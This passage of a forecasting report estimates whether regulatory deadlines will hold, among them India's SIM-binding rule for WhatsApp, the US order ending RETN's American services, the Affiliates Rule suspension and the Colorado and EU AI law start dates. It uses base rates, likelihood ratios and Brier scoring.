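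The companies had given the government several reasons to wait. They did not expect to be technically ready on both Android and Apple phones until October or November, according to the trade report *DoT extends deadline for OTT app SIM binding to December 31 2026*. The Broadband India Forum, whose members include Meta and Google, sent the department a senior lawyer's opinion that the order was unconstitutional and went beyond the law it was issued under. In a survey by the think tank CUTS International, about 86 percent of users said they let relatives use their phone or SIM for messaging. The rule would cause trouble for families that share one number across several phones.

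On 16 November the telecoms ministry told a government panel on cyberfraud that WhatsApp had not complied with India's SIM-binding rule "despite repeated reminders". WhatsApp offered to apply the rule only to "high-risk users", who it said made up 3 to 4 percent of its Indian users. The panel rejected this, partly because it doubted that the company's own risk assessments would catch the full range of threats. These details come from minutes that Reuters saw and Kanchwala (2026) summarised in *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government*.

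The panel exists because India's Supreme Court ordered the government to deal with digital arrest scams. Free Press Journal's *India's Supreme Court Asks WhatsApp To List Measures* (2026) reported that the court has also told WhatsApp to set out its own measures against them. But three groups have asked the department to apply the rule only to accounts that show signs of misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Limit SIM-binding to risky accounts, groups urge DoT* (2026). Their request is close to what WhatsApp offered. On 4 December, Deccan Chronicle's *SIM Binding From January 1* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

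### Choosing a rate for WhatsApp

Ultimatums to social networks and messaging services, where 12 of 14 deadlines held, are a poor reference class for India's rule. Most of them gave six weeks' notice or less, while India's rule gave three months' notice and the government has already postponed it once.

Dates that came straight after a single postponement are a closer match. The coded tables contain nine, from seven disputes. TikTok supplies three of the nine, so it is better to count each dispute once:

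- The date held for Twitter in Russia, registration in Indonesia and the EU's marking rule for older AI systems.
- It did not hold for TikTok, Huawei's licence, Jupiter Systems or Colorado's original AI law.

Three out of seven, with the uniform prior, gives 4/9, or 44 percent. The odds are 0.8.

WhatsApp had not complied six weeks before the deadline, and the rule would disrupt many of its more than 500 million Indian users. By this report's estimate, that combination is three times as likely before a deadline that fails as before one that holds, which lowers the odds that this one holds to 0.27. But the panel has refused a compromise, and the companies no longer have a technical reason to wait. A factor of 1.5 for these two facts together raises the odds to 0.4, a probability of 29 percent, rounded here to 30.

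Scindia's firm words in February get no weight because an extension followed them. Both ratios are judgments, and if the first were one half instead of one third, the forecast would be 38 percent.

| Outcome by 30 January 2027 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp complies | 25% |
| India penalises WhatsApp | 5% |
| The government formally extends the date or pauses enforcement | 25% |
| The date passes with no compliance, penalty or extension | 30% |
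| The government accepts a materially weaker rule | 10% |
| A court blocks the rule | 5% |

A lapse is slightly more likely than an extension because India's February date and its central bank's 2018 deadline for payment data both passed without an announced extension.

The chance of a penalty on any of the services by the end of 2027 is about 15 percent. The government could act against non-compliance under the Telecommunications Act, according to Business Today's *Govt mandates 90-day deadline for WhatsApp, Signal, others to enforce SIM-device binding* (2025). But India's central bank took more than two years to restrict the card networks, and blocking WhatsApp would hurt far more people than those restrictions did.

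For the position a year later, there are two routes to a yes. If the date holds, the chance that WhatsApp still requires the SIM at the end of 2027 is about 80 percent, close to the 83 percent of coded measures that lasted a year. If the date fails, WhatsApp might still give in later in the year, and 20 percent seems reasonable for that. The total is

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38

So the rule is somewhat more likely to be working at WhatsApp in a year than in a month.

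The best evidence of compliance would be WhatsApp testing a SIM check on ordinary Indian accounts, which would raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 70 percent. A Supreme Court order requiring the SIM rule by name would raise it from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent. If there is no sign of a rollout by Christmas, the estimate should fall to about 15 percent, because a company can hardly change half of its Indian accounts in secret.

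### RETN's American services

RETN is a British company that carries internet traffic between other networks. On 27 November 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop serving American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) required RETN to warn those customers by 2 December. From 1 January it must end their services and remove its equipment from American networks, and it must send proof by 10 a.m. that day. Undersea cables that another regulator already oversees are exempt.

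The closest precedent is the ban on Kaspersky, which the department imposed under the same powers and whose two deadlines both held. With the uniform prior, those two cases give a 75 percent chance that a deadline holds. Demands on particular companies, excluding TikTok and Huawei's licence, held 72 percent of the time. The estimate for RETN is higher, at 85 percent, because the ban starts automatically, few American voters have heard of the company and its customers can buy the same service elsewhere. It is no higher because five weeks is very little time to remove equipment from other people's networks, which is a decent argument for an extension. Mok (2026) also reports in *U.S. Commerce Announces Restrictions on U.K.-based Telecom Backbone Provider RETN* that questions about the company's alleged ties to Russia remain unanswered, which could help it in court.

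Either a lawsuit requesting an emergency order or public complaints from large American networks would lower the estimate to about 70 percent. The chance that the government fines or prosecutes RETN within a year is about 5 percent, because it would have nothing to punish if RETN left on time.

The notice sets the start at midnight "EDT", which is summer time. Washington is on standard time in January, so the start there is 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve. The one-hour difference won't matter in practice, but it could decide the outcome of a badly worded bet.

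### The return of the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which extends US export restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, is suspended as part of the trade truce with China. In its latest notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security extends the suspension "through" 10 January in one place and "until" 10 January in another. A forecasting question should therefore ask whether the rule is in force at any point by 9 February.

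Governments postponed six of the ten coded export control deadlines, so the odds of a postponement start at 1.5 to 1. Both governments have publicly linked their suspensions to the negotiations. Applying a likelihood ratio of 3 for that evidence raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent. This report's estimates are 80 percent for another postponement, 15 percent for the rule's return, and 5 percent for repeal or a weaker replacement. The bureau has said it will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so it could still write a weaker replacement.

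The rate of six in ten comes mostly from Huawei's licence, so it is a weak starting point, and the forecast depends mostly on the link to China. The United States has also kept adding controls during the truce. On 16 November it issued new rules on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power, according to the legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

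The chance of a return rises to about 35 percent if the expected meeting between Trump and Xi is cancelled, and to about 70 percent if China lets its mineral controls come back first. A lack of news in the first week of January should change the estimate little, because the bureau filed its last extension only days before the suspension was due to end.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law in May with a lighter version due to start on 1 January. Eleven of the fifteen coded start dates for AI laws held. Colorado has already missed two dates, but the costly duties that led to those delays are gone, and the legislature is normally out of session until January. Another delay would need a special session or a court order within four weeks. A reasonable estimate is therefore a 90 percent chance that the duties take legal effect on time.

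Colorado has agreed with xAI not to enforce the law until a court rules on any request for an injunction, and the timetable for that request depends on when the attorney general finishes the detailed rules. There is about a 25 percent chance that Colorado will be free to enforce the law by 31 January.

This case could be coded either way. South Korea's law counted as having taken effect even though the government promised not to impose fines for a year, while Trump's pauses on TikTok counted as postponements. The 90 percent figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to send its customers notices in January, and the 25 percent figure is relevant to a company worried about state lawsuits. News of a special session would sharply lower the 90 percent figure. If xAI did not seek an injunction in time, the 25 percent figure would rise to about 80 percent.

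### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU has postponed these duties once, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. After one postponement, the formula for repeated extensions gives a 40 percent chance of another, or odds of 0.67. Another delay is somewhat less likely here because it would have to go through the full lawmaking process and because standards bodies have another year to finish their work. Multiplying the odds by a modest ratio of 0.75 to reflect this lowers them to 0.5, or a 33 percent chance. Allowing 2 percent for repeal or a much weaker replacement leaves a 65 percent chance that the duties begin on time.

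The absence of a proposal to delay is weak evidence that the date will hold, because the Commission proposed the last delay less than nine months before the rules were due, and the equivalent point for the new date is March 2027. That delay then took about eight months to become law. If the Commission has proposed nothing by the end of June 2027, the estimated chance that the date holds should rise to about 85 percent. A formal proposal before then would lower it to about 20 percent. Publication of the missing standards would be the best sign that the date will hold, and would justify an estimate of about 80 percent even in the spring.

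The first fine for breaking the high-risk rules will probably come much later. There is about a 10 percent chance that a regulator will fine a company for this by the end of 2028. Penalties also came late under the Russian and Indian data rules, and European regulators will first have to decide what counts as compliance.

### Bills that have not passed

A bill can't take effect unless it passes, so the forecast has two parts:

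P(duties start on time) = P(bill passes) × P(date holds, if it passes)

Suppose a bill on AI testing has a 25 percent chance of passing. Deadlines in laws and rules that cover a whole class of companies held 71 percent of the time, so the chance that the bill's duties begin on its start date is 0.25 × 0.71, or about 18 percent.

The second factor has to describe the bill as it would look after passing. Legislators often remove the most expensive duties to win votes, as they did in Texas, and a law without them is easier to start on time. They may also change the date. If a bill that passes has a 60 percent chance of keeping its present date, the full calculation is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.71, or about 11 percent. The wording of a question should make clear whether it refers to the date in today's draft or the one in the final law. The date in the final law is usually the one that matters to a company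 deciding whether to hire a compliance team.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If India's deadline fails, the 30 percent forecast scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. If it holds, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some platforms add up the errors for yes and no, which doubles all these numbers.

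The score rewards people for giving the probability they believe. If a deadline has a 30 percent chance of holding, a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 10 percent to look decisive scores 0.01 if the deadline doesn't hold and 0.81 if it does, for a worse average of 0.25.

One score is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 30 percent chance should still happen three times in ten. Scores from different questions aren't directly comparable either, since some questions are much easier. The RAND platform also gives its users a relative Brier score, which compares their errors with other people's on the same questions.

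### Forecasts about TikTok

The prediction markets on TikTok are hard to learn from because their payouts depended so heavily on how the questions were worded. A trader on Polymarket could have correctly predicted both the shutdown and Trump's rescue of the app and still lost money in the dispute over what counted as a ban.

The six deadlines under the TikTok law allow a test of the method used here. The formula for repeated extensions gives the chance that each deadline would be postponed, starting at 25 percent and rising with each consecutive postponement.

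| Deadline | Forecast of postponement | Postponed? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| 5 April 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| 19 June 2025 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 17 September 2025 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 16 December 2025 | 57% | Yes | 0.18 |
| 23 January 2026 | 63% | No | 0.39 |

The average is 0.30, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time, even though the formula's numbers were based partly on the TikTok cases.

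Most of the error comes from the April 2025 forecast. The January ban is coded as having taken effect, so the formula treats April as if there had been no earlier postponement, even though it was widely reported that Trump had suspended the ban and was looking for a buyer. Treating his January pause as a postponement for the later forecasts improves the average to 0.24, which is still barely better than a coin toss. In January 2026 the formula also did not account for the sale agreement that investors had signed the month before.

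This is only one dispute, and an unusual one, but it is a good reason to use the formula only as a starting point and to revise the forecast substantially in light of a plain fact, such as a signed contract or a president who wants a deal.

### Common errors

An extension makes another one more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the government will drop its demand. When India extended its deadline in April, it relaxed the rule on web logouts but kept the main demand, and by November officials were pressing WhatsApp again.

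Forecasters can also misread a government's silence, so they should find out what happens if officials do nothing by the deadline. If the Commerce Department publishes nothing before 10 January, the Affiliates Rule returns automatically. If India's telecoms department publishes nothing before 31 December, WhatsApp will probably carry on as before, because officials would have to decide to punish it.

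The third mistake is to count one decision several times. Someone who correctly predicts that the Affiliates Rule and China's mineral controls will all stay suspended in January should score this as a single forecast about the truce.
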